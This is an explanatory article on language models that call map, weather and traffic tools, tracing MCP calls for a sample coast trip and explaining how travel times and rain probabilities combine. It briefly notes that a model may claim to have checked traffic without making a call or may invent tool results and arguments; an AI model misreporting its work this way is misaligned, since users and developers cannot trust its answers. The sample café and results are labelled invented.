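# Tool-Augmented Language Models That Use Maps, Weather, Traffic and Other External Data

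## What is a tool-augmented language model?

A tool-augmented language model is a language model that can call external programs, such as a route planner, a weather lookup or a calculator. The model interprets a question, writes requests to the programs and turns the results into an answer. The programs supply what the model lacks, mostly current information and exact calculation, and some also carry out actions, such as booking a table. *ToolDial* (2025), a dataset of conversations between users and such systems, also describes the model as adapting its next step to what the programs return, so one question can lead to several requests and sometimes to a question back to the user.

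A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers train it on a very large body of text, called *training data*, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called *parameters*, until the predictions are good. The parameters store what the model has retained about subjects such as geography or the usual weather in April. They stop changing when training ends, so they gain no new facts after that.

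Suppose a user asks a language model, "Can I drive to the coast by six, and will it be dry?" It is a quarter past four on a Friday, the coast is ninety minutes away in ordinary traffic, and the user hopes to eat at a particular café on arrival. A model without tools has probably learned roughly how far the coast is from the nearest city, that Friday afternoons are slow, and that November is wetter than June. But the user has only fifteen minutes to spare, so the answer depends on the traffic on that road this afternoon. Neither that traffic nor this evening's forecast existed when the model was trained. The café may have kept late hours last year and closed for good since. Even the time of day and the user's location are missing unless a program provides them.

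In *TALM*, the Google paper that gave these systems their name, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) described what language models lack as "ephemeral, changing, or private data". Traffic is ephemeral, opening hours change, and the user's location and calendar are private. They argued partly against the idea that bigger models would solve the problem, because a bigger model memorises more facts but those facts can go out of date. When asked "What is wordle?", their plain model answered "a word generator", while the version with a search engine described the online game in which players have six guesses to find a five-letter word.

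A language model without tools also lacks current weather data. In the first screenshot of Microsoft's *OpenAI chat functions on Android* (2023), a user asks a sample chat app for a weather report, and the app replies that it has no current data. The post then adds a live weather source to the app. The app's reply is better than a made-up report, which models sometimes give when they lack data. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations.

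A language model can handle some parts of a request without tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates tools that make a task easier from tools that make it possible. A calculator is the first kind, since a model can do some arithmetic unaided, and a source of current weather is the second. The survey also lists tasks where tools had added little, including translation and summarising, because a strong model already does them well alone. In the coast example, the model needs no tool to work out that "dry" refers to rain, or to put a travel time and a forecast into one readable sentence.

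### The basic terms

A model's *context* is the text it can read at one time. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything that other programs have added. Because the model's parameters don't change after training, live traffic data can affect an answer only if it is in the context.

A *tool* is a program outside the model that the model can call. Definitions differ slightly. *Augmented Language Models*, an earlier survey by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023), requires that the tool's output return to the model's context. Wang and colleagues use a broader definition that requires only that the program run outside the model and that the model write the call and its inputs. A route planner is a tool under both definitions. How a tool works internally doesn't matter, so a forecast tool might look up a table or run its own neural network.

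Most map and weather tools get their information from a *data service*, an outside provider. One map provider may supply separate tools for finding a place, planning a route and checking traffic, although people often use "tool" and "data service" to mean the same thing.

Each tool comes with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of its name, its purpose, its arguments (the inputs it needs) and the values they may take. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) provides the standard example, a tool named get_current_weather that takes two arguments, a location, which can be any text, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. A *tool call* is the structured request that a model writes from this schema. For the question "What's the weather like in Boston?", the model's call names get_current_weather and gives Boston as the location. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a research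 benchmark, writes a call as a pair c = ⟨nᵢ, argsᵢ⟩, where nᵢ is the name of tool i and the arguments must fit that tool's parameter specification pᵢ.

The model only writes the tool call, as text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) notes that a model's output can contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them. Software around the model detects the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Parisi and colleagues showed this sequence with a question about how hot New York would get that day. Their model wrote a weather lookup with the region set to NYC, and the lookup returned a precipitation chance of 10, a high of 20°C and a low of 12°C. The model selected the high from these three figures and answered that it would be 20°C.

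The coast question needs more than one lookup, and traffic has to come first, because it determines the arrival time and the useful forecast is the one for that hour. An *agent* is a model together with the software that lets it make tool calls over several steps. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition from a standard AI textbook, in which an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A trip planner meets both definitions, though a model with only a calculator would arguably not meet the stricter one.

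*Grounding* means basing an answer on retrieved data instead of the model's memory. The statement "It will be dry at six" is grounded if it is based on a forecast the agent has just fetched, but not if the model wrote it because summer evenings in the area are usually dry. The wording can be the same in both cases, so readers can't tell whether the statement is grounded without some sign of where the information came from.

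### Reading and acting

Some tools only retrieve information, such as a forecast, a travel time or a list of cafés. Others change something in the world by sending a message, placing an order or reserving a room. Mialon and colleagues illustrated the difference by contrasting a document retrieval program with a robotic arm. Mistakes can be more serious with the second kind of tool. An agent can easily repeat a bad weather lookup, but if it books a non-refundable room for the wrong night, somebody loses money.

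A tool call has the same form whether it retrieves information or takes an action. Mialon and colleagues pointed out that a model writes code to solve a sum in the same way as code to move a robotic arm, and OpenAI's function-calling examples include both get_current_weather and send_email. Developers therefore have to keep track of which tools act. In 2023, OpenAI advised them to have users confirm any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting publicly or making a purchase. Its first web-browsing tool for ChatGPT could fetch pages but not submit forms. More recently, a common connection standard has let providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive so that applications can require approval for the destructive ones, according to the newsletter Strategize Your Career's *What's New in MCP in 2026* (2026).

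The line between tools that observe the world and tools that change it is not always clear. Wang and colleagues put computation in a separate category, since a calculator does neither, and noted that one tool can belong to several categories. Their example is the database language SQL, which can both look up records and insert them. Reading data can also have consequences. OpenAI observed that a tool for searching private documents has no external effects, and that the main risk lies in privacy and who may see the data. Similarly, requesting a forecast for a particular beach at six o'clock gives the weather provider a hint of where somebody plans to be.

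### History, 2021 to 2024

Researchers had given language models calculators and document search by about 2020. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and it cited those quotations in its answers. In May 2022, Parisi and colleagues presented a general method for attaching tools through plain text. *ToolHaystack* (2025) credits them with introducing the concept of the tool-augmented language model.

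*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023) presented a model from Meta that chose which tool to call and when. It learned to do this from examples it had largely generated itself. Its five tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar that returned today's date.

Within weeks, on 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which it compared to "eyes and ears" for a language model. Three of the first twelve outside providers, Expedia, KAYAK and OpenTable, handled travel or restaurant bookings. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI added function calling, which let any developer describe tools to its models in a standard format. It had trained the models to detect when a request needed a tool and to write the call in the right form.

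Each connection between an application and a data source still needed its own code. OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement that open standards would emerge. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Developers could build against this one protocol instead of maintaining a separate connector for each source.

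### Ask Maps in 2026

Anthropic wrote the MCP standard and gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025). *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that 98 times as many MCP tool calls went through OpenAI in August 2026 as in January. It doesn't give the January number, so the absolute volume can't be calculated from this figure.

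Most people encounter tool use inside a finished product. For maps, the most prominent example is Ask Maps, a conversational feature of Google Maps that runs on Google's Gemini models. Google launched it in the United States and India on 12 March 2026. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026), Google's launch announcement, gives sample questions that a keyword search handles badly, such as whether there is a public tennis court with lights where one could play tonight. Ask Maps replies in conversation and shows a customised map.

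Ask Maps draws on several kinds of data, some of which go out of date much faster than others. Google Maps has information on more than 300 million places, including reviews from a community of over 500 million contributors, and a review can stay useful for years. Traffic data goes out of date quickly. Maps takes in more than 5 million traffic updates every second, and drivers report over 10 million crashes, roadworks and other disruptions a day. Ask Maps also uses the places a person has searched for or saved. In Google's example, a user whose friends are coming from another part of town to meet after work asks for a cosy place to eat. Ask Maps suggests convenient places midway between them that serve vegan dishes, because it has a record that the user likes vegan restaurants.

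Google expanded Ask Maps on 6 August. *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026) describes live departure times for buses, trains and ferries, current hotel prices, and a link to Gmail that lets Ask Maps take account of a flight or a hotel reservation. The Gmail link is off unless the user turns it on.

Google released the planning features on 16 November 2026. According to its *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep*, a user can ask for a plan for anything from a day's shopping to a three-day coastal road trip and get a day-by-day schedule with a numbered pin for each stop. On the day of travel, the schedule shows live traffic and whether the next stop is open, and the user can ask to add a viewpoint or a lunch stop. A companion feature covers parking, charging, weather, likely delays and tolls when someone looks up directions, though so far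 only in the United States. An American driver can therefore get most of what the coast question requires from one app. Ask Maps also expanded to 30 European countries that day, bringing it to more than 200 countries and territories. Google's announcements describe what the user sees but not which tool calls the Gemini model makes to produce it.

Over the same months, Ask Maps moved from reading towards acting. Google explained in the summer that the system searches several reservation platforms for free restaurant tables and provides links, and the user completes the booking. The August version goes further with takeaway food in the United States by putting the chosen dish in the user's cart, and the user reviews and completes the order. The November version can look for beauty, pet-care, car-repair and home-repair appointments, also only in the United States at first, and can telephone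 local businesses. International Business Times' *Google Maps Can Now Plan Your Entire Road Trip* describes those calls as a way to check availability, after which the user picks a slot. The purpose of the calls is reading, but they also take up the time of the people who answer them.

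## How does a model call a map or weather service?

The tool calls behind Ask Maps aren't public, but Google sells developers a set of map tools for their own agents. It documents every argument those tools accept, so we can trace the coast question through them one call at a time. Most of the steps are the same for any tool, whether it plans a route or searches a library catalogue.

### One cycle, from schema to answer

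Before the user types anything, the *host software*, the program that runs the conversation with the model, puts the schemas of the available tools into the context beside the developer's instructions. A schema has a formal part, which lists the arguments and their types so that software can check them, and a prose part for the model. The prose part for the weather tool in Google's *MCP Reference* is about a thousand words long and includes rules on time zones, air quality and missing pollen data.

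When a lookup would help answer the user's question, the model writes a tool call in the format its developer trained it to use, then stops. No request has gone to any data service yet.

The host software then finds the call in the model's output, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, and applies the developer's rules, which may include asking the user for permission. Next, it adds the credentials and sends the request. Google's map tools, for example, accept an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer, in a header of the web request. Because the host adds the key, the model doesn't need to see it.

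After the host adds the data service's reply to the context, the model either writes another call or answers the user. Developers usually cap the number of rounds because a model can otherwise keep calling tools for a long time without answering.

The host has to stop the model each time it finishes writing a call. Otherwise, the model may go on to write the result itself, because results follow requests in the text it learned from. The user could not tell an invented travel time from a real one by looking at it.

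Because other software executes the call, the developer can refuse it, change an argument or log it. A model's request to book a hotel room has no effect until a program sends it. A model can also write "I checked the traffic" when no call was made, so the evidence of a call is in the host's log.

When a call fails, the error also comes back to the model as text. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, separates *protocol errors*, such as a request for a tool that doesn't exist, from *tool execution errors*, which a model has a better chance of fixing. In its example of an execution error, the call gives a departure date in the past, and the error message includes today's date, so the model can retry with a valid date. The specification recommends that applications always pass execution errors on to the model.

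### Constrained decoding

A host must parse a call before running it. Most systems write the arguments in JSON, a text format of named fields, quotation marks and brackets, and one missing quotation mark can make the whole call unreadable. *Constrained decoding* prevents such errors by blocking, as the model writes, any continuation that would break the format.

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token t a probability p(t), and the software picks one. Under constrained decoding, another program first works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid call. If A is the set of those tokens, the program sets the probability of everything outside A to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

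p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A), for t in A

p′(t) = 0, for every other t

Suppose the model is about to fill in the travel_mode argument of Google's route tool, which can be DRIVE, WALK, BICYCLE or TRANSIT, and that each of these words is a single token. The model gives CAR a probability of 0.5, DRIVE 0.3 and WALK 0.1, and spreads the last 0.1 over other words that aren't in the schema. The software drops CAR and those other words because the schema doesn't permit them, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so DRIVE gets 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and WALK gets 0.25. The software picks one of the two, the program works out a new set A of permitted tokens for the next position, and the process repeats until the closing bracket. A call that reaches the bracket is certain to fit whatever part of the schema the program enforces.

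That guarantees only the form of a call. A place name is free text, so "Springfield" passes whether or not it is the Springfield the user meant. An invented place ID also passes if the schema requires only text. Some rules are not in the formal part of a schema. For example, Google's weather tool rejects a request that gives an hour without a date, and the model can learn this only from the prose description or from the error.

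Constrained decoding can lead a model to invent a required argument. Google's route tool, for example, requires an origin. If the user hasn't given one and the model starts the call anyway, constrained decoding forces it to fill in the field, and it is more likely to write a plausible city than to say the origin is unknown. Google instructs the model in the tool description to ask the user before making the call, but constrained decoding can't enforce this because it applies only after the model has decided to write the call. The MCP specification therefore requires servers to validate every input, even if it is well-formed.

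### Host, client and server

A shared standard such as MCP saves more work as the number of connections grows. Connecting n models to m services separately takes n × m connectors, and a shared standard cuts that work towards n + m, according to @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a November 2026 article in the Japanese trade press. For five models and eight services, that means thirteen pieces of work instead of forty.

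The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the software into host, client and server. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat app or a trip planner. It manages the model, keeps the full conversation and enforces permissions. It also runs one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server. A server is a program that provides tools. It may run on the user's computer or, like Google's map server, at a web address. An app for the coast trip might have one client for Google's map server and another for a restaurant-booking server.

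A client sends a server a tools/list message to find out which tools it offers. The server replies with each tool's name, description and schema, which the host copies into the model's context. When the model writes a call, the client sends it to the server in a tools/call message. The model may choose tools by itself, although the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

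Servers aren't supposed to have access to the whole conversation or to one another. For the coast trip, Google's server would receive a café's name, a starting point and an hour, while everything else the user had typed would stay with the host. This protects privacy only if the model leaves private details out of its requests. A search query is free text, so if the model writes "quiet café to tell my sister about the divorce", Google also learns about the divorce.

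A server must also identify the caller. Google accepts either an API key or OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. With OAuth, the application requests a *scope*, which lists what it may do, and Google has a scope for the map tools alone. MCP also allows a server to return a shorter list of tools to a caller with fewer rights.

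### The July 2026 revision

MCP versions are named by date, and the current one in December 2026 is 2026-07-28. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next version and announces that new versions will generally follow every six months after that.

The July version made the protocol *stateless*, which means that a server no longer has to keep a record of a connection between requests. Under the previous version, from November 2025, the client and server first exchanged setup messages, and the server could issue a session ID for the client to include in every later request. This was awkward for a large service running on many machines, because each request had to reach the machine that held the session's record, or the machines had to share their records. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol,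 2026), every request now carries its protocol version and a statement of what the client can do, so any machine can answer it.

Some tasks still need memory, such as filling a shopping cart over several calls. For these, the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) prescribes explicit *handles*. The server returns an identifier, and the model includes it as an ordinary argument in the next call. Google's route tool already works this way. It returns a token for each driving route, and the model can pass that token to another tool to find petrol stations or cafés on the way. The token expires after ten minutes, so it may expire before the user decides what to do. @IT points out that the state still has to be kept somewhere. An agent that keeps it in the conversation has a longer context to process at every step.

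A server now also attaches an expiry time to its tool list, so a client can reuse the list instead of requesting it again. The server can also stop a tool call partway through to request missing input, such as the user's approval of a price. The client gets the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. Clients must now keep credentials from different authorisation servers separate. If an authorisation response states its issuer, the client must check the issuer before using the response. This closes a loophole that let an attacker confuse a client about which authorisation server it was dealing with.

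The project has marked three old features for removal, including one that lets a server use the host's model to generate text, but they will keep working for at least twelve months. Older and newer clients and servers will therefore coexist for some time. Google's reference pages for its map server don't specify which revision it uses, and their sample requests omit the version details that the July revision requires.

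### The coast trip, call by call

Google now sells Maps Grounding Lite under the name Maps Experience agent tools. The current documentation, Google's *Maps Experience agent tools*, lists six tools. One searches for places, one searches along a route, one computes routes, and one looks up weather, air quality and pollen. The other two convert names or map links into place IDs. A *place ID* is Google's fixed identifier for a single place, which avoids ambiguity when a name may be shared by several places.

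In this example, a user is in Portland, Oregon, at 4:15 pm on Friday 20 November 2026 and hopes to eat at the Gull Rock Café in the seaside town of Port Ansel. The host has put the user's location, the date and the time into the context. The café, the town and all the results below are invented, and the JSON leaves out fields that don't matter here.

Developers can easily forget to give the model the current time. The sample trip planner in Google's *Grounding AI agents with real-world geospatial context using Maps Grounding Lite MCP* adds the date, but not the time, to the model's instructions when the program starts. The route tool assumes the trip starts immediately, so it would still return a duration, but an agent without a clock couldn't use that duration to work out an arrival time.

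The model begins with the café, because there is little point in driving to a closed one. Its first call, in the MCP wrapping that the client adds, looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_places",
    "arguments": {
      "text_query": "Gull Rock Café, Port Ansel, Oregon opening hours"
    }
  }
}
```

The server returns a short summary and a list of the places in it:

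```json
{
  "summary": "Gull Rock Café is open until 9 pm on Fridays.",
  "places": [
    {
      "id": "ChIJ-invented-cafe",
      "location": {"latitude": 45.61, "longitude": -123.94}
    }
  ]
}
```

An AI model at Google writes the summary. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for this tool lists structured fields for the place ID, coordinates, links and attribution, but none for opening hours. The agent therefore gets the closing time from a sentence that another model wrote. It can pass on the link to the café's page, where the user can check the hours.

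If the user hadn't asked about a particular café, this call would have been unnecessary. The route tool accepts a name or an address directly, and Google's description discourages a search whose only purpose is to find coordinates. Here the search has produced a place ID as a by-product, and the model copies it into the second call, to compute_routes:

```json
{
  "origin": {
    "lat_lng": {"latitude": 45.52, "longitude": -122.68}
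  },
  "destination": {"place_id": "ChIJ-invented-cafe"},
  "travel_mode": "DRIVE"
}
```

The copying has to be exact. In its advice to developers, Google warns against letting a model make up place IDs, and its sample instructions permit only those that search_places has returned. An altered ID might fail, which the agent would at least notice, or it might belong to another place. The result of the second call is brief:

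```json
{
  "routes": [
    {"duration": "5400s"}
  ]
}
```

That is 5,400 seconds, or ninety minutes. The model adds it to 4:15 and gets an arrival time of 5:45. Only now does it know which forecast to request. The weather tool takes whole hours, and its description instructs the model to round down, so 5:45 pm becomes hour 17. The third call, to lookup_weather, uses the same place ID:

```json
{
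  "location": {"place_id": "ChIJ-invented-cafe"},
  "date": {"year": 2026, "month": 11, "day": 20},
  "hour": 17,
  "capabilities": ["WEATHER"]
}
```

The server replies with a forecast:

```json
{
  "weather": {
    "date_time": "2026-11-21T01:00:00Z",
    "time_zone": "America/Los_Angeles",
    "precipitation": {
      "probability": {"type": "RAIN", "percent": 10}
    }
  }
}
```

The date in this result is correct, because 1 a.m. on Saturday in UTC, the international reference time, is 5 p.m. on Friday at the café. Google's tool expects the date and hour in the place's local time but returns weather times in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of Oregon in November. A model that didn't convert the time might conclude that it had the wrong day's forecast, or tell the user that the figure was for 1 a.m.

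After three calls, the model answers that the user should arrive at about 5:45, that the café is open until nine, and that there is a 10% chance of rain. Every call was valid and each statement rests on retrieved data, but the answer is still unsafe to act on because the ninety-minute travel estimate doesn't include this afternoon's traffic.

### The traffic option

By default, compute_routes ignores live traffic, incidents and closures. To include them, the model has to set an argument called routing_preference to the value ROUTING_PREFERENCE_TRAFFIC_AWARE_OPTIMAL. Suppose there is a long jam on the road to Port Ansel. The same trip could then look like this, again with invented results but with Google's real prices:

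| | Default | With live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 90 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Arrival | 5:45 pm | 6:25 pm |
| Forecast hour requested | 17 | 18 |
| Chance of rain | 10% | 60% |
| Price of the route call | 0.7 cents | 1.4 cents |

The jam makes the user miss the six o'clock deadline and pushes the arrival from a forecast hour that is dry into one when rain is likely. An agent that had also requested hour 18, to cover the meal, would have found the rain but not the delay. Even live travel times are estimates, as are forecasts.

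Google charges for each request at one of two rates. *Essentials* requests cost $7 per thousand after the first 10,000 in a month, and *Pro* requests cost $14 per thousand after the first 5,000. A route request is Pro if it uses live traffic or has more than ten intermediate stops, and a search along a route is always Pro. The difference is less than a cent for a single request, but a company whose agent computes 100,000 routes a month and makes no other requests would pay $1,330 at the Pro rate and $630 at the Essentials rate, before any volume discount.

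Google suggests several ways for developers to reduce costs. One is to instruct the model to use the traffic option only when the user asks for a current travel time. A stricter one is to forbid Pro options altogether. An agent under that rule can't get live traffic from these tools, but it can still state an arrival time with confidence.

An agent may leave out traffic data even if nobody has told it to save money. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for compute_routes instructs the model to choose the traffic option only if the user asks about traffic, congestion or a traffic-adjusted arrival time. A person would understand "Can I drive to the coast by six?" as a question about traffic, and a capable model may well do the same, but a model that followed the description literally would keep the default because the question mentions none of these. For a broad question about outdoor conditions,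 the weather tool's description instructs the model to request pollen data along with the weather, and returned pollen data makes the request Pro, which is billed at a higher rate. An agent could therefore pay more for pollen data that nobody mentioned and still omit the traffic data needed to tell whether the user can arrive on time.

The mistake is hard to spot from the result. A route comes back with a distance, a duration and an attribution, and sometimes a token or the shape of the route, but no field shows whether the duration includes traffic. The model or the developer has to check the original call. By contrast, Google's separate routing interface for programmers can return two durations for one route, one based on real-time traffic and one on historical traffic alone, as Google's *Set traffic options* explains. The same page equates the traffic-aware optimal setting with the mode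 used in the Google Maps app, so a user who checks the agent's ninety minutes against the app may see a very different number.

Developers can make the choice themselves instead of leaving it to the model. Each of the six tools is also available as an ordinary web request outside MCP, and the developer's code can set every option in that request. A trip planner could turn on live traffic whenever the user is driving today and has a deadline, and leave it off for a rough comparison of holiday destinations. Otherwise, the agent can at least mention that its driving time doesn't include current traffic.

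### Grounding built into the model

Google also sells a more automatic option, Grounding with Google Maps, as part of the Gemini models that developers use through Google's platforms. Once a developer switches it on, Gemini decides when to query Google Maps and returns an answer with citations. With the agent tools, the model also decides when a lookup would help, but it has to write a call that the developer's software can inspect and stop.

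| | Maps Experience agent tools | Grounding with Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to query | The model proposes a call; the host can block or change it | Gemini |
| What comes back | Separate results for places, routes and weather | A finished answer with citations |
| Live traffic in driving times | Only with the Pro option | Included in route information |
| Weather | Yes | Not among the listed data |
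| What the developer can inspect | Each call, its options and its result | Mainly the answer and its citations |
| Models | Any that support MCP or web requests, subject to Google's terms | Gemini |

Under the terms in the last row, Google forbids developers to use the agent tools with a model whose provider trains on the model's inputs.

For a developer who already uses Gemini and wants restaurant suggestions in a chat window, built-in grounding is less work and avoids the risk of accidentally using the default that ignores traffic. It is less suited to the coast question, which also needs a forecast from another source for the hour of arrival. To request that forecast, the developer's software needs the driving time as a number. The agent tools return it in a separate field, while built-in grounding may require the software to extract it from a sentence. A log of the separate calls also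 makes it easier to find out whether a wrong answer came from choosing the wrong café, leaving out the traffic or misreading the forecast.

With built-in grounding on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the developer can supply the user's coordinates and choose whether Gemini may look up places, routes or both. By default, it may look up only places, according to Google. Gemini could then find the café and its opening hours on Google Maps but give a driving time without looking it up.

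## How are map, weather and traffic data combined into one answer?

The answer to the coast question presents a closing time, a driving time and a chance of rain as if they were equally reliable, although the closing time is a stored fact, the driving time is a prediction, and the chance of rain is a probability for one place over one period. The model or programmer that combines them has to know what each number means and make sure they all refer to the same place and hour.

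### What each source provides

A *place record* holds information that someone entered or confirmed on a past date, such as a café's position and opening hours. It has no margin of error in the usual sense, because a listed closing time is either right or wrong. The record is more likely to be wrong as it ages, and some fields go out of date faster than others. A town's coordinates hardly ever change, while a seaside café may change its hours twice a year. The date of the last check is therefore worth keeping with the record, if the provider supplies one.

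A *traffic speed* is an estimate from recent measurements, mostly of phones and vehicles moving along the road. The map company TomTom refreshes its speeds every minute, according to its *Traffic Flow service*. Given a pair of coordinates, the service returns the current speed on the nearest stretch of road. In the sample response in TomTom's *Flow Segment Data*, traffic takes 153 seconds to cover a stretch that would take 90 seconds on an empty road, a speed of 41 km/h instead of 70. The response also includes a confidence value of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, which measures data quality, not the probability that the speed is right. The same sample marks the road as closed, so an agent that read only the speed would send the driver down a closed road.

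A *travel time* is a prediction, because the driver will reach most of the route later. Somebody who leaves Portland at 4:15 reaches the last few miles around six, when the speeds measured there at 4:15 are out of date. Google's routing service for programmers therefore combines live traffic with historical patterns, and gives live traffic more weight the sooner the trip starts. Google's *Specify the traffic model type to use* describes three settings: a best guess, an optimistic estimate based on good traffic days, and a pessimistic estimate based on bad ones. For one sample trip, the optimistic estimate is 1,238 seconds (about 21 minutes) and the pessimistic estimate is 2,436 seconds (about 41 minutes).

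On an exceptionally bad day, a trip can take longer than the pessimistic estimate. Google's best guess can also fall outside the range between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates, because it takes live traffic into account.

Other services estimate traffic without live data. Geoapify's *How to Include Traffic in Route Time Calculations* compares two results for a drive across San Francisco, about 8 minutes on empty roads and 24.5 minutes with approximated traffic. The service chose a different route when it included traffic, so the slower trip is also shorter, at 3.5 km instead of 6 km. Geoapify warns developers not to label the approximation "live traffic" and advises them to save the traffic model's name with any duration they store. Without that name, an agent could compare an empty-road time for one route with a rush-hour time for another and recommend the wrong one.

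### What "30% chance of rain" means

In the United States, a 30% chance of rain means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) will fall at a particular point during a stated period. The period is typically twelve hours, as Marsh (2007) explains for the National Weather Service in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* On the service's clickable map, the "point" is a square five kilometres on each side.

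If forecasters give one chance of rain for a whole county, that percentage applies at every point in the county, according to the American Meteorological Society's *probability of precipitation (POP)*. A 30% chance does not mean that rain will fall on 30% of the area, as people often assume. The percentage also doesn't indicate how hard or how long it will rain.

Britain's Met Office uses another definition. According to its *What does this forecast mean?*, the hourly forecast gives the chance of at least 0.1 mm of precipitation within one hour, and the three-hourly forecast gives the chance of at least 0.3 mm within three hours. Two services can therefore show very different percentages for the same expected weather.

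Suppose an hourly forecast shows a 10% chance of rain for each of twelve hours. The chance of at least one wet hour is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²) if the hours are independent, but 10% if the whole period will be either wet or dry. The real chance usually lies between these, since wet hours tend to come together. An agent can't convert exactly between hourly chances and the chance for the whole period without knowing how strongly the hours are linked, so it should at least keep each percentage labeled with the period it covers.

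### Matching the place

*Geocoding*, turning a name or address into coordinates, is best done once for each place. If the route tool and the weather tool look up "Port Ansel" separately, they may use different towns. A place ID prevents this within Google's services, but TomTom's traffic service needs coordinates, so an agent that mixes the two providers has to store both the ID and the coordinates.

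How accurate the point must be depends on its use. An error of a hundred metres rarely matters for a weather forecast that covers a five-kilometre square. A traffic lookup returns the road closest to the point, so the same error can make it return a quiet lane instead of the motorway beside it.

Data sources also differ in the order of coordinates. TomTom puts latitude first, while GeoJSON, a common format for map data, puts longitude first. A program can easily catch a swap for Portland, because −122.68 is not a possible latitude. But TomTom's sample request uses a point near Amsterdam, at latitude 52.41 and longitude 4.84, and swapping those numbers gives a valid point in the Indian Ocean off Somalia. To catch that error, a program has to check that the point is in the expected country.

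Units cause similar trouble. TomTom gives speeds in kilometres per hour unless the request specifies miles, and its sample response lists a speed of 41 without a unit. An agent that read this as miles per hour would underestimate the driving time on that stretch by 38%.

### Matching the hour

Time zones and daylight saving time can shift a forecast period without changing its name. Marsh explains that the National Weather Service's "Tuesday" runs from 7 am to 7 pm Eastern Standard Time, which is 8 am to 8 pm on the clock in summer. A 7:30 pm dinner therefore falls in "Tuesday" in July but in "Tuesday night" in January. Systems usually handle this by storing every time in UTC and converting it to the destination's local time only when a tool or the user needs it.

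The coast trip needed a forecast for the hour of arrival, and a user who also wants to know about the drive needs one for each point on the way. The arrival time at point i is

tᵢ = t₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dᵢ

where t₀ is the departure time and each d is the driving time for one leg. The program then looks up the forecast for the square that contains point i at time tᵢ. For the coast drive with its traffic jam, the result might look like this, with invented forecasts:

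| Point | Minutes from start | Local time | Forecast hour | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | 0 | 4:15 pm | 16 | 5% |
| Foothills | 45 | 5:00 pm | 17 | 10% |
| Mountain pass | 85 | 5:40 pm | 17 | 30% |
| Port Ansel | 130 | 6:25 pm | 18 | 60% |

An agent that asked for the weather "now" would get hour 16 in every row and miss the rain at the coast.

The chance of meeting rain at one or more of these points is at least 60%, the largest figure in the last column, and would be 76% if rain at the four points were independent. Averaging or adding the column would give the wrong answer. Checking more points would give more detail but cost more. On a 130 km road, one lookup per five-kilometre square means about 26 calls, or 18 cents at Google's basic rate, so a developer might prefer to check a few points where the weather is likely to change.

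A program may need to read the columns of a single forecast differently. In the Met Office's hourly table, the temperature is for the exact time shown, while the chance of rain covers the hour that begins then. For an arrival at 6:25 pm, the program should use the chance of rain listed for 6 pm, but it can reasonably estimate the temperature from the 6 pm and 7 pm values.

The arrival time is itself uncertain. Suppose there is a 30% chance of arriving between five and six, when the chance of rain is 10%, and a 70% chance of arriving between six and seven, when it is 60%. If rain doesn't affect the arrival time, the chance of rain in the hour of arrival is

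0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45

A single lookup for 6:25 would have given 60%, and one for 5:50 would have given 10%.

### Rain and lateness together

Rain often does affect the arrival time. Take another Friday, on which the chance of rain is 0.3 and the chance of being late is 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

But wet roads are slower. If the chance of being late rises to 0.4 when it rains, the chance of both is

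0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

which is twice as high. The table shows all four outcomes, with the overall chance of being late held at 0.2 in both columns.

| Outcome | Independent | Rain makes lateness likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and late | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Rain and on time | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Dry and late | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Dry and on time | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Because rain and lateness tend to occur on the same days, a user is more likely to arrive both late and wet, and also more likely to arrive on time and dry, than if the two were independent. An agent that assumed independence would be too optimistic for a user who dreads arriving late and wet, and too pessimistic for one who wants to arrive on time and dry.

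Weather and traffic services do not normally supply the 0.4, so a developer would have to estimate it from records of past trips. Without such records, the two original figures show only that the chance of both is between 0 and 0.2. The developer also has to avoid counting the rain twice. If it is already raining, a live traffic estimate may include the slower driving, in which case adding a further delay for wet roads would overstate the total delay.

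### Two forecasts, or the same one twice

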